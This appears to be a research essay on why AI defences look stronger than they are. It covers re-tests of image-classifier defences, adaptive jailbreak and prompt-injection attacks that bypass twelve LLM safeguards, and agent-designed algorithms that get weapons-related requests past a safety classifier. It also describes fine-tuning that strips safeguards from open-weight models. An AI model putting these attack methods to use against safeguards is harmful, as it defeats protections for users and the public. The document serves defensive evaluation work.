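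Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, shows how this happens. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. In a ten-level version, the row has a 1 for every tenth that the value exceeds, so 0.68 becomes 1111110000. If PGD tests whether raising the value slightly would increase the loss, it finds a gradient of zero, because 0.69 has the same code, and it leaves the value unchanged. If this happens across the whole image, the attack ends where it started and the tester counts the image as defended. But the attacker is allowed to raise 0.68 to 0.71, which has the code 1111111000, and enough of these jumps can still change the label.

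The designers knew that ordinary gradient descent would not work on their encoding, so they built an attack specifically for it, and the defence kept 50% accuracy under that attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran the real encoding to get the classifier's answer but replaced the encoding's staircase function with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong everywhere but points in roughly the right direction, and the attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

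Designers can also mask gradients by accident. With the usual loss, the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. If the top class leads another by 20 points in the classifier's raw scores, the other class has a probability of about 2 in a billion, which is still large enough to preserve the sign of the gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 10 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but the lead becomes 200 and the probability falls to about 10^-87. That is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD stops working. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published model with this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

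Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible, but the researchers averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices and cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

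Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking that anyone can check for. One is that an attacker who can see the model's parameters does worse than one who can't. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses. A third is that the attack sometimes fails even when the attacker may change the image without limit, and so could simply replace the picture.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

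Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks before publication in 2017, but about a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. The team then re-tested thirteen recent defences from three top conferences and got past all of them without new techniques.

Some of the original tests had stopped too early. One defence, a group of classifiers trained to disagree with each other, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% after attacks of only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and running the attack three times on each image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a wrongly classified image and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack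 reduced it to 0%.

Another defence, based on error-correcting codes, kept nearly 40% accuracy even when the attacker could change every colour value by 0.5. That is enough to turn any picture into the same grey square, so no classifier with ten equally common classes could do better than about 10%. The result was a warning sign, but the designers took the graph showing it as evidence that they were not masking gradients. The misleading result came from a pair of operations that cancel out mathematically but are unstable on a computer. Tramèr and colleagues removed them, improved the attack, and cut accuracy at the usual limit on image changes from 57% to under 5%.

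The most worrying case is asymmetrical adversarial training, because its designers seemed to have done everything right and the team that re-tested it expected it to survive. The defence uses a separate detector for each class. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors. An attacker has to fool only one, so their attack wasted much of the change it was allowed to make to an image. Targeting one class at a time cut accuracy from 55% to 37% for one version of the defence and from 30% to 11% for the other.

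| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy in the re-test | Year of re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 2018 |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image first) | 46% | 9% | 2018 |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | 2018 |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% | 2018 |
| k-Winners Take All with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | 2020 |
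| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | 2020 |
| Disagreeing classifiers | 48.4% | 0% | 2020 |
| Mixup inference (blends in other images) | about 57% | 43.9% | 2020 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | 2020 |

The rows aren't comparable with each other because the datasets and the limits on the attacker differ. Mixup's 43.9% also makes the defence look more effective than it was, since the underlying classifier scored 42.5% without it.

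A failed adaptive attack is much weaker evidence of a defence's robustness than it seems when the people who built the defence also designed the attack. They probably stop looking once the attack fails, because they wanted it to fail, while an outsider would try a different attack.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, published in March 2020, to test defences without relying on the tester's judgement. It runs four attacks in turn with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss unaffected by rescaling the classifier's scores. The third attack also uses gradients. The fourth uses up to 5,000 queries to the classifier instead, so masking gradients doesn't stop it.

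Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a systematic search that adapts to the defence only in small ways, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. A version that needs slightly more computation found lower accuracy than the designers had reported in all but one case, and the basic version found accuracy more than ten percentage points lower than reported for 13 models. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Their evaluation included four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. AutoAttack only partly broke two of the four that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely, and it cannot be applied directly to detectors. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand.

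RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has since made AutoAttack the standard test, and its maintainers invite outsiders to submit better attacks on the listed models. They also restrict entries to keep out defences that only block gradient attacks.

### What survived

Adversarial training is the defence that lasted. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the case for its modern form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ordinary training chooses the classifier's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst version of each image that the attacker could produce:

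min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The trainer runs PGD on each batch of training images to approximate the inner maximum, then adjusts the parameters so that the classifier labels the altered images correctly. The method therefore depends on PGD finding something close to the worst case. Madry and colleagues found that PGD often reached about the same loss from different random starting points, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that no nearby points had much higher loss.

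Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in 2018, and said that their attacks did not invalidate its designers' claims. Two years later, Croce and Hein still counted it among the few approaches that nobody had defeated. The robust accuracy of cascade adversarial training, a closely related method, fell only from 16% to 15% when re-tested, though under a tighter limit on the attacker. For thermometer encoding, it fell from a reported 80% to 30%.

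Adding a mechanism to adversarial training often lowered accuracy under attack. Thermometer encoding scored 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone, and k-Winners Take All, which deliberately scrambles the gradient, ended at 0.16%. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, fell to 32%, while plain adversarial training of the same type of network gave over 40%. PGD, the attack used during training, could not find the real adversarial examples through the masked gradient, so the classifier never learned to resist them. AI developers who retrain safeguards on reported jailbreaks face a similar limit, because the retraining can only be as good as the search that produced the jailbreaks.

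Robustness has improved slowly since then. A 2019 model that added unlabelled images to adversarial training has 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, according to RobustBench. In May 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party tracker, ranked a 2023 model first with 71.1%. The tracker lists only three models, so the best verified result may be higher. At 71.1%, an attacker can still make the classifier fail on about 29 of every 100 small photographs with changes that people can't see. Ordinary classifiers had reached about 95% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 2018.

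Robust classifiers also make more mistakes than ordinary ones when nobody is attacking them. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the newest robust classifiers have come closer to ordinary ones in accuracy but still lag substantially, especially on harder datasets. Their protection also mostly covers the kind of change used in training. A classifier trained against small changes to every pixel may do badly against large changes to a few pixels.

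The defences that survived were simple and left the gradient intact. Their designers had attacked them hard before publishing and made modest claims about them. In hindsight, when a paper reported much higher accuracy than plain adversarial training without explaining why, the defence had more likely weakened the test attacks than made the classifier more robust.

### Whether the re-tested defences were typical

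The objection that researchers picked easy targets has some force against the 2020 study. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and kept only one when they expected two to fail in the same way. They published every result from their original list, including the partial breaks, so they didn't hide any defences that survived. But because of how they chose the list, thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of how often published defences fail.

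The objection is much weaker against the earlier studies. Carlini and Wagner tested the first seven papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues tested all nine ICLR 2018 defences that fitted their criteria, including the two they couldn't break. Nine is a small sample, though. If those defences were a random draw from similar ones, seven failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The nine had also passed peer review at a selective conference, so the defences that reviewers rejected may well have been worse.

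The AutoAttack study covered the most defences and found the least damage, with roughly a quarter of the models losing more than ten points. This is probably partly because many of them were variants of adversarial training, which tends to lose a few points under a better attack instead of collapsing. AutoAttack is also weaker than an attack designed by hand, so the true losses were probably larger. These studies provide little evidence about defences with proofs, such as randomized smoothing. Athalye and colleagues deliberately left out two provable defences.

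Designers of language-model defences mostly didn't adopt tailored testing. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged that adaptive testing of these defences was worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. When they re-tested twelve of the defences, the results were much like those of the 2017 to 2020 re-tests. Many of the designers had reused fixed lists of old jailbreaks, and others had run a generic attack without adapting it to the defence.

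## Language-model defences re-tested with stronger search

Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences in October 2025, most of them built to stop prompt injection rather than misuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. An assistant asked to look up a meeting might then send the user's files to a stranger. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Both kinds of attacker can write almost any text and change it after seeing how the model responds, so the re-test is still highly relevant to judging misuse safeguards.

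### The twelve defences

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text are trusted. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows that request. RPO adds a passage optimised to block known jailbreaks.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks and the other two target prompt injection.

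Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that flag suspicious text, much like the classifier safeguards on commercial models. The first three are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks, while Model Armor's design is secret.

The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and if the model fails, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the assistant tries to take the same action in both runs, such as sending the same email, the instruction must have come from the untrusted text.

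### One loop, four kinds of attack

All the attacks repeat the same four steps. They generate candidate texts, score how close each one came to working, select the best, and update how they generate the next batch.

The gradient attack adapts the method that worked well on image classifiers, but it is slow on text. The standard version tunes a string of 20 tokens over 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable and used theirs only on RPO.

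In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model without safety training writes an attack, receives the target's reply and a score, and tries again, up to five times. It does this in 32 separate sessions for each test case. A training algorithm then adjusts the attacking model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The researchers also gave the attacking model the methodology section of the paper describing the defence.

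The search attack evolves the attack text without changing the attacking model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It keeps a pool of earlier attempts and prompts the model to improve on a few of them, for up to 800 queries. A critic model rates each attempt from 1 to 10. Without these ratings, the search could not distinguish failed attempts that came close from those that did not.

The fourth attack was a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

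### What happened to the defences

For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful ones by hand. The table shows the main results, with a dash where there is no comparable static figure.

| Defence | Success of static attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 4% | over 95% |
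| RPO | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| StruQ | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% (its designers' figure) | 96% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | near zero (its designers' figure) | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The two MELON figures give a rough estimate of how much it helps to keep the defence secret. A search run without any information about the defence still found texts that affected the real run and not the dummy one. Full knowledge of the design raised the attack's success rate by only 19 percentage points.

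The rows aren't comparable because the defences were tested on different benchmarks and models. The 1% for Spotlighting is especially favourable because it was measured on the MetaSecAlign model, where the same static attacks succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% with no defence.

Nasr and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using the same model throughout and including a no-defence baseline. They ran it on 80 test cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant handles email, travel bookings and workplace chat. The last column gives the share of the benchmark's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

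| Defence added | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks Gemini completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
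| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

On Gemini, most of the defences barely slowed the search. PIGuard did best, but it nearly halved the amount of useful work the assistant did. The GPT-5 Mini results are harder to interpret. Spotlighting and PIGuard seem to have helped. A gap of six points is only about five test cases, so it could easily be chance. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

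### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

The GPT-5 Mini columns show the problem with static attack sets. The static attacks scored 0% against every defence and 0% against the undefended model, so even a useless defence would have had a perfect result on this test.

Designers often build a defence using the same public attacks that appear in the test, or close variants, so the test mostly measures whether the defence stops attacks it was built to stop. In most of machine learning, such overfitting is a partial failure, since a spam filter that only recognises last year's spam still catches some of this year's. It is worse in security because attackers look specifically for attacks the defence wasn't built to stop.

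*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompt-injection defences based on prompting, training, filters and secret signals all check whether text looks or behaves like a known injection. None of them checks whether the assistant's next action makes sense given what the user asked for. An attacker can therefore keep the same goal and change the wording until the text no longer looks like an injection.

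Generating more training examples doesn't necessarily fix this. He and colleagues point out that an automated attacker tends to find one approach that works and repeat it, so a thousand new examples may be a thousand versions of the same trick. Image classifiers trained on attacks that were too weak had a similar problem.

The result of an adaptive attacker's first attempt is also a poor predictor of the result of its tenth. Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios for *Adaptive Adversaries* in which an AI attacker reads the target's responses and changes its approach. When they counted only the attacker's first message, the attacker succeeded 0% to 1% of the time.

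Static lists of attacks are still useful for catching bad defences, though passing one is little evidence that a defence is strong. If a filter misses attacks that anyone can download, its designer doesn't need a more demanding test to know that it's weak.

### People against automated search

Participants in the competition tried to plant an instruction that the assistant would follow. They could watch its reasoning and actions, but they didn't know whether a defence was present. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone and 69 against MELON.

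The organisers ran each task with and without the defence, and submissions often had a higher success rate against the defended version. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. PromptGuard is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants may have applied what they learned on one version to the other, or stronger players may have spent more time on the defended one. The success rate in an open competition is therefore a bad measure of a defence, because it depends on who took part and how often they submitted.

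A better comparison uses the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attack tried. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29.

This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people may have attempted a scenario while the search was run only once. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best scored 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two participants. So the automated attack was roughly as good as one strong competitor, and much worse than a crowd. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have improved its score considerably, because the results varied a lot from run to run.

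Other data suggest that automation can do better than people. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But people who write their own attack software are probably better attackers anyway, which may explain some of the gap. The 29 scenarios are more informative for a developer deciding how to test a safeguard. A developer who used only the automated search would have passed about nine scenarios that somebody could break.

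### How automated graders get it wrong

In a prompt-injection test, a program can usually check whether the attack worked, for example by checking whether the assistant sent an email. These checks sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals in the competition. In a misuse test, someone has to judge whether an answer would really help a person do harm. Because there are thousands of answers to judge, researchers usually leave this to another AI model.

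Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured how inaccurate such graders can be. They first tried to reproduce an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic and supposedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. They got answers, but most were vacuous or incoherent. They then collected 1,361 responses to harmful requests, paid five people to rate each one, and compared the median rating with the scores from several automated graders, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

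The simplest grader counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. Its scores were 0.48 too high on average. A grader that asked a language model whether the target had refused gave scores 0.35 too high. OpenAI's moderation filter gave scores 0.16 too low on average, but its error was larger on responses that people considered at least somewhat harmful, where its scores were off by an average of 0.76.

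Both kinds of mistake come from measuring the wrong thing. A model can fail to refuse and still say nothing useful, while dangerous instructions can be perfectly polite, so a filter for toxic language misses them. Souly and colleagues' own grader, StrongREJECT, scores usefulness directly:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. A vague but fairly persuasive answer, with 0.25 for specificity and 0.75 for persuasiveness, scores 0.5. A grader that checks only for refusals would give it 1. StrongREJECT's scores were on average only 0.012 higher than the human ratings, and the average difference, ignoring direction, was 0.077.

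Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, because rewriting a request the way a jailbreak does makes models worse at answering it. This is one reason that counting non-refusals exaggerates the danger, and it matters most for difficult tasks such as hacking, where a confused answer is of little use.

Newer graders still disagree. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six of them on the same human-labelled responses. In a set of 330 responses with no outright refusals, people had judged 73 to be successful jailbreaks. Mu's error rates imply that the grader from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, flagged about 85, of which about 30 were wrong, and missed about 18 real successes. Because these errors partly cancel, the grader's total is close to the human count, but the errors would still mislead a developer who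 needed to know which jailbreaks to fix.

The best of the six, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores them separately. It agreed with people on 95.2% of these responses. One of Mu's two datasets came from the people who designed JADES, which would normally cast doubt on the result, but JADES also came first on the other.

A further problem is that an automated attacker optimising the grader's score may find a way to raise it without breaking the defence. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen with StruQ. Their attacker learned to exploit the tendency of language models to repeat themselves, which gave high scores that were not evidence about the defence. They therefore checked the successes by hand. A grader that is accurate on ordinary responses may be much less accurate on responses that an attacker has optimised to score highly.

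### How far the results apply to misuse safeguards

Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against users who want harmful help. Both failed almost completely, but two defences are a small sample, and neither resembles the combination of classifiers and account monitoring that protects a current commercial model. The four detectors are closer in design to those classifiers, and they also failed, though on a different task.

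The search attack started afresh on each test case and could use a different text each time, so none of the success rates measures universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is harder to find because one method has to work on most requests.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't limit computing power, but when the search succeeded, it usually did so quickly. The median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. These low numbers weaken the objection that the attackers had unrealistically large budgets. A more serious concern is that the search had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which ordinary customers can't see.

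The researchers mostly tested the defences one at a time, while developers use several together. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that detectors relying on distinct signals should be harder to beat in combination, because the attacker has to get past all of them with the same text. But Nasr and colleagues say that stacking detectors doesn't solve the problem. Their data allow a partial check, because they ran the external defences on both Llama-3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of it.

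| External defence | Success on Llama-3.3 70B | Success on MetaSecAlign | Median queries, Llama | Median queries, MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |
| MELON | 95% | 84% | 13 | 77 |

Adding the retraining to PIGuard didn't lower the attacker's success rate, and adding it to MELON lowered the rate by 11 points. But the median number of queries in successful searches doubled for PIGuard and rose sixfold for MELON. This increase hardly matters if attackers can keep trying indefinitely, but it could matter a great deal if the developer bans accounts after a handful of suspicious requests, because an attacker might then lose several accounts while making 77 queries. The re-test had no bans, so it can't show how much account monitoring would have helped.

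The results do not give a failure rate for published defences in general, because the team chose the twelve defences to cover a range of techniques. They left out systems such as CaMeL, which fix the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not have worked against them in most of the chosen scenarios. These action-level defences restrict what the assistant can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), nobody yet knows whether they would withstand a strong attack designed for them.

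### Later re-tests and how designers have responded

Earlier in 2025, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues bypassed each of eight defences against prompt injection more than half the time. Most re-tests since October have also found that defences do worse against stronger attacks, though the size of the effect has sometimes differed.

He and colleagues re-tested seven of the same twelve defences on two much smaller models. On one model, the average success rate of the strongest attack against each defence rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. On the other, the gap was only 11.5 points. Both increases are far smaller than those in the October study. Small models may be too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions, which would make any defence look better. The comparison between static and adaptive attacks is also a little unfair to the defences, because the static figure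 covers 420 cases and the adaptive one covers 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

One re-test found a defence that held. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions, using more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. An ordinary program that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result doesn't transfer easily to misuse, because the developer knew exactly which secrets to block, and nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon.

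In response, He and colleagues built RETA, a defence that trains the model to reason about whether each action serves the user's request. They rewarded the attacker used in training for variety as well as success. None of the six adaptive attacks they tried on RETA worked more than 10% of the time. *MINE* (2026) describes another defence, which its designers tested with a single adaptive attack they wrote for it. That attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one dataset and 23.20% on another.

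These numbers are better evidence than a static test, but the people who built each defence also chose the attacks. The image-classifier re-tests showed how often this makes a defence look stronger than it is, and I expect an outside team would get noticeably higher success rates against both defences.

*RAISED* (2026) is more cautious and claims robustness only against static attacks. It also tried an adaptive attack, but for most combinations of model and defence the attack never scored above zero, so it had no signal to improve on. The paper leaves this result out because a failed optimisation run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". That is the right decision, since projected gradient descent also got stuck on image classifiers with masked gradients, which were still easy to fool.

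Testing still varies between defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that the designers of one recent defence for web-browsing assistants hardened it against adaptive text attacks, while the designers of another didn't consider tailored attacks.

### AI agents that break defences

The re-tests so far needed experts, who are scarce. If AI agents could do this work alone, every developer could run an adaptive test before release, and every attacker could run one too.

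In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents could break image-classifier defences. They gave an agent each defence's paper and code, and asked for altered images that would fool the defended classifier. They narrowed 612,495 research papers down to 46 whose code they could still run, which gave 51 working implementations. They added 24 cleaned-up versions of known defences from a teaching course.

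The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and Sonnet only 13%. Scores on clean exercises are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent handles messy research code. Some of the defences already had published breaks, which could have made the test too easy, but the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* found that even giving the model the attack paper didn't help much.

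These figures are from the first half of 2025, and agents have become much better programmers since then, so 37% is probably far too low for current models. The benchmark also covers only image classifiers, where the attacker has a clear numerical target.

In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, coding agents such as Claude Code read the source code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence, DRIFT. The agents found the hidden prompts and assumptions and wrote attacks to exploit them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. Data Sentinel and MELON are particularly vulnerable to an attacker that can read their code in minutes, because they depend on keeping something secret.

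In *Claudini* (2026), agents invent the attack algorithm instead of writing individual attacks. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, starts with the code and results of more than 30 published algorithms. It proposes a new one, runs it on a fixed computing budget, checks the score, and repeats this about 100 times. People can step in if the agent gets stuck or starts to game the score.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, so this is a direct test of a misuse safeguard. The researchers used 40 harmful requests the agent hadn't seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm got 19 of them (47.5%) past the filter, and the agent's best algorithm got 32 (80%). A second, independent run reached 75% with a quite different algorithm, so the first result wasn't a fluke.

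The other target was the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. An algorithm that the agent had developed on smaller, unrelated models made MetaSecAlign produce a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82% of cases. If the designers had tested MetaSecAlign with the strongest algorithm available at the time, they would still have overestimated its robustness to an algorithm that an agent could develop soon afterwards.

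The agents mostly recombined existing ideas. When Opus 4.6 started with only one published algorithm and internet access, its best result was far worse. This is little reassurance to defenders, because anyone can use the published algorithms, and Nasr and colleagues also broke the twelve defences they tested without any fundamentally new technique.

*Claudini* argues that this kind of automated search should become the minimum test for any new defence. It is a reasonable minimum for open-weight models. The algorithms need gradients, so outsiders couldn't run them directly on a filter that a developer keeps on its own servers. An attacker who gets a harmful request past a filter also still has to get a useful answer from the model behind it, and the experiment on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B didn't include such a model.

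## Safeguards in open-weight models re-tested by fine-tuning

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can change the model itself instead of looking for a prompt that gets past its safeguards. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Refusal training barely resists fine-tuning. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), researchers at FAR.AI removed the refusals of Meta's Llama 3 models with 51 training examples. To estimate what an attacker would gain, they scored each model by multiplying its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology by the share of dangerous requests it answered. The gap in scores between the original and retrained models widened with model size, because larger models know more.

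Publishing the weights also removes most of the other layers of protection. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that neither access rules nor the developer's classifiers can protect a copy on someone else's computer. The developer also has no account to ban. A failed attempt uses some of the attacker's computing time but goes unnoticed.

Developers also cannot undo a break in an open-weight model's safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can roll back all copies of a model after its release. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old one keeps working, and a single person who strips out the safeguards can upload the result for everyone else. An open-weight safeguard therefore has to withstand attacks that people invent years later.

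Developers of closed models also have some reason to care whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that thieves could leak a closed model's weights, and that some companies already let customers fine-tune closed models.

### How tamper-resistant training works

Tamper-resistant training tries to find parameters that are safe now and would still be safe after an attacker's fine-tuning. The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first suppress the model's dangerous knowledge with an ordinary method. Then they repeat a loop in which they simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the parameters), measure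 how much the attacker gained, and adjust the original model so that the same attack would gain less. In symbols, they look for

min over θ of [ a · (average over simulated attacks A of L_TR(A(θ))) + b · L_retain(θ) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters and A(θ) is those parameters after a simulated attack. L_TR is large when the attack succeeds, L_retain is large when the model gets worse at harmless tasks, and a and b set the balance between the two. Adversarial training of image classifiers has the same nested structure, except that the simulated attacker alters a picture instead of the model. Both methods have the weakness that the defence learns to resist only the attacks its designers simulate.

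Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of 64 further steps takes a lot of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate the effect by treating the attacker's total change to the parameters as a fixed amount added to θ. They can then calculate the best adjustment for the attacked model and apply it directly to the original.

The choice of L_TR made a big difference. When the researchers tried to make the attacker's training go badly, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better, and the simulated attackers eventually made no progress at any step.

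RepNoise, which Domenic Rosati and colleagues published in 2024, has the same goal but doesn't simulate an attacker. It trains the model so that its hidden activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise, while keeping its performance on ordinary text. This is meant to leave no harmful information for fine-tuning to recover.

### The re-test of RepNoise and TAR

The RepNoise paper claimed that a model protected with the method still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported tests against 28 attacks. Its main measure was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for weapons knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

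Qi and colleagues repeated the designers' attacks on the models the designers had released, with small changes. The original code for RepNoise always used the training examples in the same order, so every repeat of the test gave the same result. Qi and colleagues first shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates (how far each step moves the parameters), the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

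TAR failed in the same way. Its designers had reported that two of three attacks on the biology version did not raise accuracy and that the third raised it to about 45%. Over five runs with different random seeds, the best result for each of the three attacks was above 60%, compared with about 70% for the model before any safeguard. The reported figures were within the range of the new runs, so the designers had measured correctly but repeated the attacks too few times. Someone attacking a model on their own computer can repeat the attack and keep the best result.

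Replacing the designers' training code with a widely used public library made the attacks on both defences more reliable, as did small changes to the training settings. Qi and colleagues found that TAR made the first few steps of fine-tuning extremely unstable, and they suspect that this instability provided much of the protection. With settings that avoided it, the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. TAR's designers had chosen a loss meant to hinder attackers at every step. The outcome resembles gradient masking in image classifiers, where defences disrupted the standard attack without removing the weakness.

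Even without fine-tuning, the first TAR model's score depended on how it was tested. It scored about 25% in the standard test format, but over 45% when the researchers asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and graded its full written answers. A second version fixed this problem but was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions and did worse on a range of ordinary tasks.

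The number of attacks was misleading too. Of the 28, 20 were variations of one kind of fine-tuning on one dataset. Two used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small add-on, and LoRA largely defeated TAR. The designers had reported this, but two failures out of 28 barely changed the average, even though a real attacker would just use LoRA. The later version of the TAR paper claims resistance only to "hundreds of steps" and acknowledges that robustness to LoRA-style attacks varies.

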